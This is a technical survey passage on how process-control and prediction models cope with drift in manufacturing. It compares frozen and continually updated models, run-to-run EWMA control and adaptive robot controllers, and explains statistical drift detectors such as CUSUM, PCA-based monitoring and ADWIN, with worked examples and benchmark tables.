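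Giving a network a humidity reading also introduces new sources of error. If the humidity sensor drifts, the model will recommend settings for the wrong humidity. Air humidity is also only an indirect measure of the moisture in the plastic. Granulate in a closed dryer stays dry on a damp day, while granulate in an open hopper takes time to absorb moisture. In many factories, damp days are also warm, so the training data may not allow the model to separate the effects of humidity and temperature. The model could then recommend poor settings on a cool, damp day even if every sensor is accurate.

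An experiment could separate these effects by making parts from dry and damp granulate, both at constant settings and at settings chosen by the network. If damp granulate made the parts 0.10 g lighter at constant settings but only 0.04 g lighter at the network's settings, the network would have removed 60% of the effect. If the parts were 0.15 g lighter at the network's settings, it would have increased the effect. Further runs could measure the harm from a drifting humidity sensor by raising its reading without changing the air or the granulate.

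Such a test takes more runs with a generative model than with an ordinary network, because a generative model starts from random numbers and can produce different settings under identical conditions. If the recommended injection speed varies between requests with a standard deviation of 2 mm/s, and a slightly damper day shifts its average by 0.5 mm/s, it would take about 130 requests at each humidity for the shift to be twice its standard error. An operator who asks once on a dry day and once on a damp one could easily see a difference of 2 or 3 mm/s that is almost all due to chance.

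## Comparisons of frozen and updated models as conditions drift

A frozen model keeps the same parameters once it is in service, while an updated model's parameters change as new data arrive. Updating models to handle drift has considerably reduced prediction errors on production data. But an updated model can only be as accurate as the measurements it learns from, and it can adapt to a fault that needs repair.

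### Two production records from wafer etching

Chip makers etch features into silicon wafers but measure those features on only some wafers, because measuring every one costs too much. They estimate the feature sizes on the rest from sensor data recorded during etching, a method called virtual metrology. In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026), Choi, Lee and colleagues compared frozen and updated models on two production datasets, D1 with 899 wafers and D2 with 5,798.

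Readings from representative sensors crept upwards over the recording period, and the measured feature size shifted from mostly lower values in the early months to mostly higher values later. A model fitted to the early months therefore received inputs unlike its training data and had to predict sizes that were rare in that data. Choi and colleagues list equipment ageing, maintenance, process adjustments and sensor calibration drift as typical causes, but don't say which of these caused the changes in their data.

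Their own method, GRAPE, adds three numbers:

prediction = global model + feature correction + environment correction

The global model is a linear regression on summaries of the sensor signals, such as a signal's average or the time it takes to peak. Its weights stay fixed after training.

The feature correction is a second, smaller linear model. It uses the features that correlated with the global model's errors in the training data, and its weights start at zero. After each wafer, each weight changes in proportion to the latest error and to its feature's value on that wafer.

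The environment correction is built from running averages of recent errors. GRAPE keeps one average for all wafers, one for each machine, one for each etching chamber and one for each combination of machine and chamber. Averages based on more wafers count for more. After each wafer, the relevant averages change according to

μ ← (1 − α) · μ + α · error

If wafers from one chamber suddenly come out 1 unit larger than predicted and α is 0.1, that chamber's average error reaches 0.65 after ten wafers. A separate, faster term handles abrupt jumps.

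Choi and colleagues kept the wafers in time order. They trained on the first 25%, chose settings on the next 5% and tested on the next 10%. They did not use the last 60%, the blind period, to choose any model or settings. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in each dataset's own units.

| Model | D1, test | D1, blind | D2, test | D2, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear model | 0.171 | 1.297 | 1.092 | 1.138 |
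| Frozen neural network | 0.172 | 1.292 | 1.048 | 1.151 |
| Frozen Transformer | 0.182 | 1.302 | 0.878 | 0.869 |
| Linear model refitted to recent wafers | 0.195 | 0.728 | 0.886 | 0.854 |
| Linear model adjusted after each wafer | 0.165 | 0.988 | 0.853 | 0.810 |
| AdaOTP, a growing set of predictors | 0.179 | 0.231 | 0.784 | 0.815 |
| GRAPE | 0.165 | 0.210 | 0.766 | 0.796 |

On D1, the frozen models were about seven times less accurate in the blind period than in the test period, while GRAPE got only slightly worse. The feature size had jumped, but the frozen models kept predicting values near the old level. The standard deviation of the true sizes works out at 0.18 in the test period and 1.03 in the blind period, so the change was far larger than a micro-variation.

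D2 changed more gradually, and the benefit was smaller. GRAPE's error in the blind period was 30% below the frozen linear model's but only 8% below that of the frozen Transformer, a more flexible type of network. It was also only 11% below the error from always predicting the period's true average, which nobody could have known in advance.

Updating could also make predictions worse. In the D1 test period, before the jump, the linear model refitted to recent wafers had a 14% larger error than the frozen one. When there is little drift, refitting to a short stretch of data mostly adds noise.

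Nearly all of GRAPE's gain depended on the environment correction. Without it, the blind error rose to 1.233 on D1 and 1.131 on D2, eliminating 94% and 98% of the improvement over the frozen linear model. Apparently the updated model mainly had to correct for a shift in the overall level, and much less for a change in how the sensors related to the product.

The test supplied the true measurement after every prediction, which favored the updated models. A factory that could measure every wafer that quickly would have little need for virtual metrology. The test also didn't include a neural network retrained every few weeks, which is common practice, so it doesn't show how much of the gap retraining would close.

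### Correcting the recipe after every run

Chip makers have long used a running average of errors to adjust the process itself. In run-to-run control, the recipe stays fixed while a wafer or batch is in the machine, and the controller changes it before the next run. Suppose an etching step removes

y = a + b · u

nanometres in u seconds, where b is the etch rate and a is an offset that drifts. The controller estimates the offset from the last measurement and then picks the time that should hit the target y*:

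â_t = λ · (y_t − b · u_t) + (1 − λ) · â_(t−1)

u_(t+1) = (y* − â_t) / b

This estimate is an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), in which each measurement has 1 − λ times the weight of the one after it. With a target of 100 nm, a rate of 2 nm per second and an estimated offset of zero, the controller etches for 50 seconds. Maintenance then changes the chamber so that the true offset is −4 nm. With λ = 0.5, the next three runs go as follows.

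| Run | Etching time | Measured depth | Offset in this run | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 s | 96 nm | −4 nm | −2 nm |
| 2 | 51.0 s | 98 nm | −4 nm | −3 nm |
| 3 | 51.5 s | 99 nm | −4 nm | −3.5 nm |

The error halves with each run. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

u_(t+1) = u_t − (λ/b) · (y_t − y*)

which is the integral controller from the heated tank, with one step per run. It removes a lasting offset completely and passes on the full error of the measuring instrument.

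If the offset drifts by s per run, the estimate settles s/λ behind it. Raising λ reduces this error but makes the controller respond more to random scatter, which multiplies the standard deviation of the depth by √(1 + λ/(2 − λ)). Late measurements add to the lag because the offset keeps drifting before they arrive. The table assumes a drift of 0.2 nm per run.

| λ | Lag, prompt measurements | Lag, measurements 10 runs late | Increase in scatter |
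|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 nm | 4.0 nm | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 nm | 2.4 nm | 15% |
| 1 | 0.2 nm | 2.2 nm | 41% |

When measurements arrive ten runs late, even the fastest updating leaves an error of more than 2 nm, so the wafer study's assumption of immediate measurements matters a lot.

Quality results are normally delayed in other industries too. In iron ore sintering, a plant heats fine ore until it fuses into lumps, and laboratory results arrive some time after the model has predicted the quality. Zhao, Yang and Wang (2026) studied this process in *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series*. Their method compares the distribution of recent sensor data with that of older data, adjusts the network as soon as the two differ, and corrects the remaining bias when the laboratory results arrive. They report better predictions than the competing methods on long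 plant records. However, if the ore changes in a way that affects quality but no sensor reading, the early adjustment cannot respond and the plant has to wait for the laboratory. The model could be trained on its own estimates in the meantime, but Zhao and colleagues warn that errors in those estimates can accumulate.

Researchers have also tried to replace the EWMA rule with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Process Control with Application in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Li, Du and Jiang (2021) trace the rule to 1995 work by Sachs and colleagues and compare it with learned controllers in simulations. One learned controller fits a process model, chooses the best action according to that model, adds the outcome to its data and repeats. Another adjusts the policy directly, without a process model. Li, Du and Jiang conclude that the learned controllers had advantages,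 particularly for nonlinear processes, where the linear formula above no longer holds.

Those simulations are now five years old, and their theory is of limited help with a new drift. The version with a process model learns from many repetitions of the same production sequence, which suits a drift that recurs in the same way after every cleaning. According to the same study, a process model of the wrong form biases the estimates and increases variation. Under the study's formula, predictions also become less certain as the new action moves further from the average of past actions. A controller that has settled down has tried almost the same etching time in every run, so its data are little help in predicting the effect of a very different time. The model is therefore least certain when a drift calls for a large change.

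### Tests with updating switched on and off

When an updated model controls a machine, each update also changes the data the model learns from next. The clearest evidence about this comes from experiments that run the same controller with and without updates.

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated four-legged robot controlled jointly by several networks. Each network receives only a random selection of the readings and proposes an action, along with a variance that expresses how uncertain the proposal is. The controller averages the proposals, giving more weight to those with lower variance. For example, if one network proposes 0.2 with a variance of 0.01 and another proposes 0.8 with a variance of 0.09, the combined action is 0.26. After every step, each network trains towards the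 combined action, so no human has to supply the right answer.

In one experiment, a robot's reading for the angle of one leg was shifted by 0.1, roughly 6° if the unit is the radian. With updating switched off, the robot could no longer move, whichever version of the networks controlled it. With updating on, networks that received 50% or 70% of the readings nearly regained their original performance over 100 episodes, but networks that received every reading did not recover.

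When each network ignores some of the readings, several of them never receive the faulty one, and their outputs can guide the rest. If all the networks use the faulty reading, they train towards a wrong answer. The method might fail for the same reason in a plant on a damp day, when humidity shifts many sensors at once. Lemmel and colleagues did not test it on a physical robot or with simultaneous errors in several sensors of different kinds.

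A controller can also adapt without changing any parameters. Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, left a robot arm's policy frozen and added a second frozen network that strengthens, weakens or shifts each command based on the motors' temperature, current and supply voltage. These readings play a similar role to the health estimates that helped simulated robots with weakened joints, but they come from sensors the arm already has.

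On a physical arm lifting an object, the correction raised the success rate from 75% to 85% with a hot shoulder joint, and from 70% to 85% with a hot shoulder and wrist. Each condition had only 20 trials, so these gains amount to two and three extra successes and could easily be chance. In simulations where the motors weakened differently than in training, success rose from 25.6% to 31.8%, but the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.1 to 11.2 percentage points. A simple formula that divides each command by the motor's assumed remaining strength reached 30.6%, so the network added little. The network also lowered success in some conditions, such as under low voltage, where one policy's success rate in the lifting task fell from 45% to 40%.

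Sagar and Senanayake also tested a classical adaptive controller, which continually adjusts to the difference between commanded and actual motion. For one policy, it raised the success rate by an average of 15.5 percentage points over seven kinds of stress, compared with 18.3 for the frozen correction. This difference is within the variation between runs, and the adaptive controller used simulator feedback that a real arm may not provide. Neither figure applies to micro-variations. By design, the frozen correction passes commands through unchanged while motor readings stay in their normal range, so it does not correct for small changes within that range.

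Gradual sensor drift is closer to what happens in a process plant. Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, simulated a small system that had to follow a slow wave. From step 300 on, the main sensor's scale drifted until it read 35% too high, with most of the change in roughly the first hundred steps. A predictive controller with a fixed model developed a lasting tracking error. A more cautious fixed-model version stayed within the limits but could not correct the error. The controller with an updated model resumed following the wave and stayed within the limits throughout.

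Two restraints contributed to this result. The controller caps how far its model can change in one step, and it stays further from the limits while its predictions are poor. When Nuchkrua and Boonto removed either restraint, the controller tracked less well or exceeded a limit. Only the sensor drifted in this simulation, so a test in which the process can also change is needed to show whether the controller can distinguish sensor drift from process change.

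### When the measurement itself is wrong

*When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (Zhang, 2026) shows both a strength and a weakness of updating in a study of microfluidic devices, which make tiny droplets in narrow channels. The droplet size depends on the channel shape, the liquids and the flow rates. Zhang used published tables of experiments in place of a laboratory. A model proposed a setting, the program looked up the result, and the search ended when a result came within 10% of the target. Zhang repeated this for 107 groups of experiments that the model had not seen, and then again with every result 20% too low or too high.

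| Model | Measurements needed, accurate instrument | Reads 20% low | Reads 20% high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted in advance to all results of the new group, never updated | 1.23 | 7.28 | 5.81 |
| Fitted to other experiments, never updated | 3.79 | 5.16 | 4.50 |
| Fitted to other experiments, updated after each measurement | 2.80 | 3.24 | 3.25 |

The model that had been given the correct answers in advance performed best by far when the instrument was accurate, but worst when it was inaccurate. The updated model performed only slightly worse with the inaccurate instrument than with the accurate one.

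Zhang also shifted the target to match the instrument's error, which makes updating look better in this result than it would be in practice. If the goal is a 100 µm droplet and the instrument reads 20% low, the test's target becomes a reading of 80 µm, which still corresponds to the right droplet. A laboratory unaware of the error would still aim for a reading of 100 µm, so the updated model would learn to produce 125 µm droplets. The frozen model would propose the correct setting straight away, but the laboratory would reject the droplet because the instrument reads 80 µm.

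In run-to-run control, if the depth gauge starts to read 1 nm too deep, the controller ends up etching every wafer 1 nm too shallow, just as the drifting thermometer left the heated tank too cold. A fixed etching time would keep the wafers at the correct depth.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, studied this problem in general by corrupting the signal that a model learns from and checking whether training still looked normal. In one experiment they trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, then subtracted 1 from the reward at every step and continued training. The robot's true score fell by 30 to 42%, with no visible breakdown in training. A hopping run ends when the robot falls, so the subtraction makes it less worthwhile to stay upright. In a plant that always runs for the same length of time, it would not change which actions are best. The fall is measured against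 the robot's score before the change, so part of it may be ordinary fluctuation from further training.

In another experiment, they reversed the learning signal at random, so the robot sometimes learned to avoid a good action. Reversing 30% of the signals had no clear effect, but reversing 70% cut the score by about 98% after long exposure. This is largely because reversing a share p of the signals leaves, on average, 1 − 2p of the original signal, which is 40% for p = 0.3 and −40% for p = 0.7.

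In the experiment most like a miscalibrated analyser, researchers trained a language model on mathematics problems after multiplying the final answers by 1.25 for one group, mostly problems about percentages and fractions. The training loss, which measures the mismatch with the supplied answers, fell from 0.24 to 0.007. The share of correct answers fell from 67% to 6% in that group, but only from 77% to about 70% on other problems. An engineer who followed the training loss would have seen steady improvement, and a check on average accuracy would have understated the decline in the affected group.

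More data corrected such an error only if they came from the right place. In a simulated search for the best experimental conditions, a model preferred region A to region B, although B was better. Up to ten additional accurate measurements at random locations did not change the preference in any of 19 runs. A single measurement near B changed it in 13 runs, and five measurements there changed it in all 19. The researchers had selected runs that contained this error and knew where to look, which plant operators usually don't. Still, the result is a reason not to rely only on routine samples, because operators who always sample at the usual operating point may never collect the measurement that would reveal the error.

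### Compensating for a machine that needs repair

Even with accurate measurements, an updated controller can mask wear by compensating for it. Suppose deposits in the etching chamber reduce the depth by 0.1 nm per run, and the recipe allows at most 60 seconds of etching. The run-to-run controller adds 0.05 seconds each time, which keeps the wafers within a fraction of a nanometre of the target for about 200 runs. Once the etching time reaches its limit, the depth starts to fall by 0.1 nm per run. A fixed recipe would have produced noticeably shallow etches much earlier, and someone would probably have cleaned the chamber.

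Compensation is often the right choice because it keeps the product on target until the next planned cleaning. Engineers who monitor the etching time can also see the deposits building up. This buildup is harder to detect in a retrained neural network, because the compensation is spread over thousands of parameters instead of appearing in one number. GRAPE keeps its corrections separate from the fixed model, so an engineer can see that one chamber's correction has been rising for weeks.

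Compensation can also speed up the damage. When a hot motor delivers less force, stronger commands may restore the motion for now but heat the motor further.

The monograph *Physical AI* advises engineers to find the cause of a deviation before they retrain, because retraining every time risks teaching the model to compensate for a deteriorating machine. A loose camera mount, for example, calls for repair and recalibration. If a robot repeatedly fails on a new kind of bottle cap that it sees correctly, more training examples or a changed policy may be justified. The advice rests on engineering judgement, with no experiment that compares diagnosing first with retraining on every deviation over a machine's lifetime.

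The monograph also recommends new physical trials for every revised policy. These should cover the conditions that caused the failure, tasks that worked before and the normal range of variation. The trial data should be separate from the development data. A few robots then run the new version while others keep the old one. Engineers should compare the two versions' results for each hardware version, because the average can improve even when one type of gripper performs worse. If something goes wrong, they can restore the old software, but this will not recover any samples the robot has spilled.

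### Conditions under which updating helps

The EWMA rule makes it possible to work out when updating pays. Suppose the process has moved by D and then stayed there, the product scatters with a standard deviation of σ, and the measuring instrument is wrong by B. Updating gives a smaller mean squared error than a frozen recipe if

D² > B² + σ² · λ/(2 − λ)

With an accurate instrument and λ = 0.1, any shift larger than 0.23σ is worth following. If the instrument is off by 0.5σ, the shift must exceed 0.55σ. So updating can be worthwhile even for micro-variations, provided the process drifts clearly more than the instrument.

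This matches the experiments well. Updating helped when a real, lasting change had made the frozen model wrong and correct information about the change was available. That information came from prompt measurements for the etched wafers, and from networks that did not use the faulty reading for the four-legged robot. Updating hurt when there was little drift to follow, as with the refitted model before the jump in D1, or when the learning signal was consistently wrong in one direction. With wear, updating can keep the product good but still be the wrong response, because it postpones a repair.

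It is hard to tell from the first few measurements which of these situations applies. Zhang looked for a rule for deciding, after two measurements, whether to keep updating the model, stop updating it, or switch to another model. None of the rules beat continuing to update once the comparison realistically accounted for what a full recalibration requires. In hindsight, another choice would have been better in 17% of cases, but always making the best choice would have saved only about half a measurement per search.

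Limiting the updates reduces the damage from a wrong decision. The method in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) leaves a validated soft sensor unchanged and adds a correction of limited size. It reduces or drops the correction if the signals conflict or the process is too far from known operating conditions. If the limit is 0.3 percentage points of purity, a faulty laboratory analyser can't distort the estimate by more than that, but the correction can't fully compensate for a real drift of 0.5 points.

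Another approach is to test each new version before using it. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) describes this for a computer model of a 3D-printing process. After a drift alarm, the system collects 300 data points to retrain a copy of the model, then 50 more to compare the copy with the version in use. The copy replaces that version only if it passes a statistical test. This protects against a poorly trained update but not against a faulty sensor, since the same sensor supplies both the training and the test data. The system then needs another 700 points to set up its drift alarm again, and new drift during that time could distort the alarm's baseline.

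*Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests retraining daily or weekly for slow drift, or when prediction errors stay high for several periods in a row. It adds that the right policy depends on the speed of the drift, the sensor maintenance schedule and the availability of true measurements. For example, if technicians recalibrate a sensor every Monday and the model retrains every Sunday, the model learns to correct for the week's accumulated sensor error just before the technicians remove it. Retraining after the recalibration, on data corrected for the error the technicians found, avoids this. Some plants may not have the choice, because a draft European rule for medicine manufacturing would keep self-updating models out of critical uses.

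## Statistical methods for detecting drift and how they have performed

A plant has to detect a change in conditions before it can recalibrate, retrain or repair anything in response. Operators can't see very small changes, so plants use a drift detector, a program that compares recent data with data from a period when the process was running normally. It raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. If the alarm threshold is tight enough to catch a small drift early, ordinary variation will sometimes cause false alarms.

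### What a detector can watch

The most important practical difference between detectors is whether they need true measurements of the product, which many plants get only once a shift.

| Watched quantity | Needs product measurements? | A change it can find | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (sensor readings) | No | Feed that arrives warmer than usual | Ore that alters quality but no reading |
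| Residuals between sensors | No | One of two thermometers drifting | Both thermometers drifting together |
| Prediction error of a quality model | Yes | Wear that makes parts lighter at the same settings | A failing sensor the model hardly uses |
| The controller's actions | No | A steam valve that opens further as scale builds up | Anything the controller doesn't react to |

A controller's raw actions are hard to interpret as signs of drift, because a steam valve, for example, also opens further when production rises. An engineer can instead model the usual valve opening for each production rate and monitor the residual, which is the difference between the actual and usual opening. This is especially useful when feedback hides the drift by keeping the controlled reading on target.

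Machine learning researchers usually call such changes concept drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes virtual drift, which changes the inputs, from real drift, which changes the relation between the inputs and the outcome. A detector can find virtual drift without the true outcomes but typically needs them to find real drift. For a quality model, warmer feed causes virtual drift, while a worn nozzle that makes lighter parts at the same settings causes real drift. Because real drift makes the model wrong, the slow and expensive measurements of true outcomes are hard to avoid.

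Khan and Sadaoui (2026) add in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* that methods based on the input data are more prone to false alarms and may need a lot of data. Methods based on prediction errors are easier to interpret, but they can miss changes that haven't yet made the model less accurate.

### Three charts for a single signal

The Shewhart chart is the simplest detector. An engineer calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a signal while the process is working properly, and draws limits at μ ± 3σ. Any later reading outside the limits raises an alarm. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them will fall outside the limits by chance even when nothing has changed. The chart tests each reading separately, so ten slightly high readings in a row don't raise an alarm.

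An EWMA chart applies the running average from run-to-run control to the readings themselves. The average, z_t, starts at μ. At every step the new reading gets a weight of λ and the previous average a weight of 1 − λ. The chart raises an alarm when z_t leaves the range

μ ± L · σ · √( λ/(2 − λ) · [1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)] )

Averaging reduces scatter but not a lasting shift, so the control limits can be much tighter. With the common choice of λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, they settle at 0.98σ on either side of the mean.

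CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the deviations. Each reading first becomes y = (x − μ)/σ, its distance from the mean in standard deviations. Two sums then start at zero and change with every reading:

C⁺_t = max(0, C⁺_(t−1) + y_t − k)

C⁻_t = max(0, C⁻_(t−1) − y_t − k)

The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds the threshold h. Subtracting k at each step pulls the sums back towards zero when there is only random scatter. In *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k to half the shift the plant wants to detect, because this gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is therefore 0.5, and h is often 5.

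For example, the readings of two thermometers on a distillation column normally differ by 5.0 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. From the fifth reading on, one thermometer reads 0.1 °C too high, a drift of one standard deviation.

| Reading | Difference (°C) | y | C⁺ | EWMA of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 4.91 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 5.08 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
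| 4 | 4.97 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 5 (drift begins) | 5.16 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 5.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 5.21 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 5.09 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 4.97 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5.18 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.76 |
| 11 | 5.06 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 5.15 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 0.88 |
| 13 | 5.04 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 0.79 |
| 14 | 5.14 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 0.91 |

The upper sum passes 5 at the fourteenth reading, the tenth since the drift began. The Shewhart chart raises no alarm, because no single reading is more than 2.1 standard deviations from the mean. The EWMA is still just inside its limit of 0.98.

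CUSUM also estimates the size of the shift as k plus the sum divided by the number of readings since the sum was last zero. Here the estimate is 0.5 + 5.2/10 = 1.02 standard deviations, or 0.10 °C. The sum was last zero at the fourth reading, which correctly suggests when the drift began.

### Delay and false alarms

The average run length is the mean number of readings before a detector raises an alarm. It should be long without drift and short with it. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives these values for shifts that appear suddenly and then stay:

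| Shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart, 3σ limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

A CUSUM chart detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as a Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations, so plants often run both.

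EWMA and CUSUM perform almost equally well on average, and which is faster in a particular case is a matter of chance. In the textbook's example, with a shift of 1.3 standard deviations, the EWMA chart raised an alarm at the third shifted reading, the CUSUM chart raised one at the fifth, and the Shewhart chart raised none in eight shifted readings.

Individual run lengths vary a lot around these means. In a simulation by the software company SigmaXL, a CUSUM chart averaged about 370 readings between false alarms, but the median was 255.

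Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. With k = 0.5, a drift of one standard deviation raises the sum by about 0.5 per reading, so each extra unit of h adds two readings to the delay. Without drift, the sum tends to fall, so reaching a higher h takes a less likely run of high readings. False alarms become about 2.7 times rarer with each extra unit, according to a standard approximation. Going from h = 5 to h = 8 therefore lengthens the delay from 10 readings to 16, while the average time between false alarms grows from 465 readings to about 9,600.

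The trade-off between false alarms and detection delay is much worse for very small shifts. By the same approximation, a CUSUM chart designed for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, with false alarms still 465 readings apart, takes about 230 readings to detect it. The interval between false alarms is then only about twice the delay, so an alarm is weak evidence of a shift.

A plant can also make the chart temporarily more sensitive after a repair by starting both sums at h/2 instead of zero. If the repair leaves a shift of one standard deviation, this shortens the average detection delay from 10.4 readings to 6.4. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430.

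### False alarms from hundreds of sensors

A plant that charts 300 sensors hourly can expect about 19 false alarms a day with three-sigma limits and about 15 with the CUSUM settings above, enough that operators will soon stop investigating them.

If the plant accepts one false alarm a month across all 300 sensors, each chart must average 216,000 readings between false alarms. A Shewhart chart then needs limits at about 4.6σ, and it takes an average of 5,800 hours, or eight months, to detect a drift of one standard deviation. A CUSUM chart needs a threshold h of about 11, and its average delay for the same drift grows only to 23 hours.

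These figures assume independent readings that follow a normal curve. In SigmaXL's simulation, strongly skewed data cut the average time between CUSUM false alarms from 370 readings to 161. Readings taken close together are often not independent. A tank that happens to be slightly warm will still be warm a second later, so CUSUM counts the same chance deviation repeatedly. Taking readings less often helps, as does charting the residuals of a model that predicts each reading from the previous ones.

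If each sensor has its own alarm, a humid day that shifts fifty readings at once might set off fifty alarms with a single cause, which is a reason to monitor the sensors jointly.

### Monitoring many signals with principal components

Principal component analysis finds the patterns in which signals usually vary together. An engineer collects readings from a period of normal operation, subtracts each signal's average and usually scales the signals to comparable sizes. The first principal component p₁ is the direction in which the data vary most, and λ₁ is the variance along it. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The engineer keeps the first few components, numbering a, which often account for most of the variation in hundreds of sensors.

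For each new set of readings x, the program calculates the scores t_i = p_i · x and then two statistics:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + t_a²/λ_a

SPE = ‖x − (t₁·p₁ + t₂·p₂ + … + t_a·p_a)‖²

T² becomes large when a familiar pattern is unusually strong. SPE, the squared prediction error, becomes large when the readings no longer fit the familiar patterns. The plant can then chart two statistics instead of 300 signals, and neither requires product measurements.

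The two thermometers show how T² and SPE differ. Suppose their readings rise and fall together as production varies, with a standard deviation of about 3 °C, while the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. The main component is the movement they share. If production rises and both readings go up by 9 °C, T² reaches 9, compared with a usual average of 1, and SPE doesn't change. If one thermometer drifts by 0.3 °C, T² hardly changes, but the average SPE rises tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.050. If each thermometer were charted separately, swings of several degrees would hide a drift of 0.3 °C.

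SPE can't show which thermometer is wrong, because its value is the same whether one reads 0.3 °C high or the other reads 0.3 °C low. It also can't rule out a real change in the column. If the plant starts making a product that was not in the original data, SPE may raise an alarm even though nothing is wrong.

### Comparing recent data with reference data

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of readings could plausibly come from the same distribution. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the program calculates, for every value v, the share of readings at or below v in each set. The test statistic D is the largest gap between these shares. With n readings in each set, a gap larger than about

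1.36 · √(2/n)

occurs by chance in 5% of tests. A shift of one standard deviation creates a true gap of 0.38, well above the limit of 0.27 for sets of 50. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations creates a gap of only 0.04, and the limit does not come down to that level until each set has about 2,300 readings. The 5% level is also far too generous for a whole plant, since 300 sensors tested once a day would give 15 false alarms.

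The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test handles one signal at a time, so it would miss a change in the relation between two thermometers whose separate ranges stayed the same. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all signals together. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, define it as

MMD² = ‖ average of φ(r) over recent data − average of φ(r) over reference data ‖²

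where φ turns each set of readings r into a long list of features. In practice the program doesn't calculate φ. It uses a kernel, a function that is 1 for identical readings and approaches 0 as they become more different. MMD² is the average similarity within the recent data, plus that within the reference data, minus twice the average similarity between the two. To set a limit, the program can shuffle the two datasets together many times and see how large MMD² becomes by chance.

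The kernel's length scale determines which readings count as similar. If an engineer sets it to several degrees to suit the usual temperature swings in production, a drift of 0.3 °C in one thermometer has almost no effect on MMD². Charting the difference between the thermometers is simpler and more sensitive, but the engineer has to know beforehand that the difference matters.

### Detectors that follow a model's mistakes

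The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, monitors the error rate of a model that sorts products into classes, such as good and bad. (For a numerical estimate, a plant can count every error above a chosen tolerance as a mistake.) After i products, p_i is the share of mistakes so far, and its standard deviation is

s_i = √( p_i · (1 − p_i) / i )

The program stores p_min and s_min, the values of p_i and s_i when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning and starts saving data for retraining when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2·s_min, and it declares drift at p_min + 3·s_min. After retraining, the count starts again.

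Suppose a model has been wrong on 5% of 1,000 parts, and its error rate then doubles to 10%. DDM needs about 400 more parts to declare drift. If the error rate had been 5% over 10,000 parts before doubling, DDM would need about 960, because it averages the new results with more old ones. A plant that measures quality once every eight hours would take more than four months to collect 400 results.

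EDDM, a variant of DDM, measures the distance between successive mistakes, which shrinks when mistakes become more frequent. It calculates the average distance plus two standard deviations, gives a warning when this sum falls below 95% of its highest value, and signals drift when it falls below 90%. Khan and Sadaoui recommend EDDM for gradual changes and DDM for sudden ones. They note that EDDM is sensitive to noise and so more prone to false alarms.

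ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids a fixed period of comparison. It keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1, such as mistakes coded as 1 and correct results as 0. Whenever a new value arrives, the program considers many ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If their averages differ by more than

ε = √( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) / 2 · ln(4n/δ) )

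it drops old values and checks again. Here n is the number of values in the window, and δ controls the rate of false alarms. The window therefore grows while the process is steady and shrinks after a change. This simple form of the limit is very cautious. With 500 values in each part and δ = 0.002, the averages have to differ by 0.17, so an error rate of 5% would have to rise to 22%. Practical versions also use the scatter of the data, which lets them detect smaller differences.

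ADWIN can also run without product measurements by monitoring a sensor reading or a residual, which must first be scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

### Results from benchmarks

Scoring drift detectors fairly requires knowing exactly when the drift began, which is usually unknown in real data. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore took seven real datasets, shuffled each one to remove any existing drift, and inserted changes at random points, such as swapping class labels or mixing up the values of the input signals. They counted an alarm as correct if it came during the change or within a set time afterwards.

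Of the 14 detectors compared, SEED, STEPD and ABCD consistently did best. SEED compares parts of a window, somewhat like ADWIN, and STEPD compares the model's recent accuracy with its earlier accuracy. ABCD doesn't need true outcomes. It compresses and reconstructs the inputs and monitors the reconstruction error, so it is related to SPE. Tuning each detector on the other six datasets gave much better results than using its default settings, so plant engineers shouldn't expect a detector to perform well without tuning.

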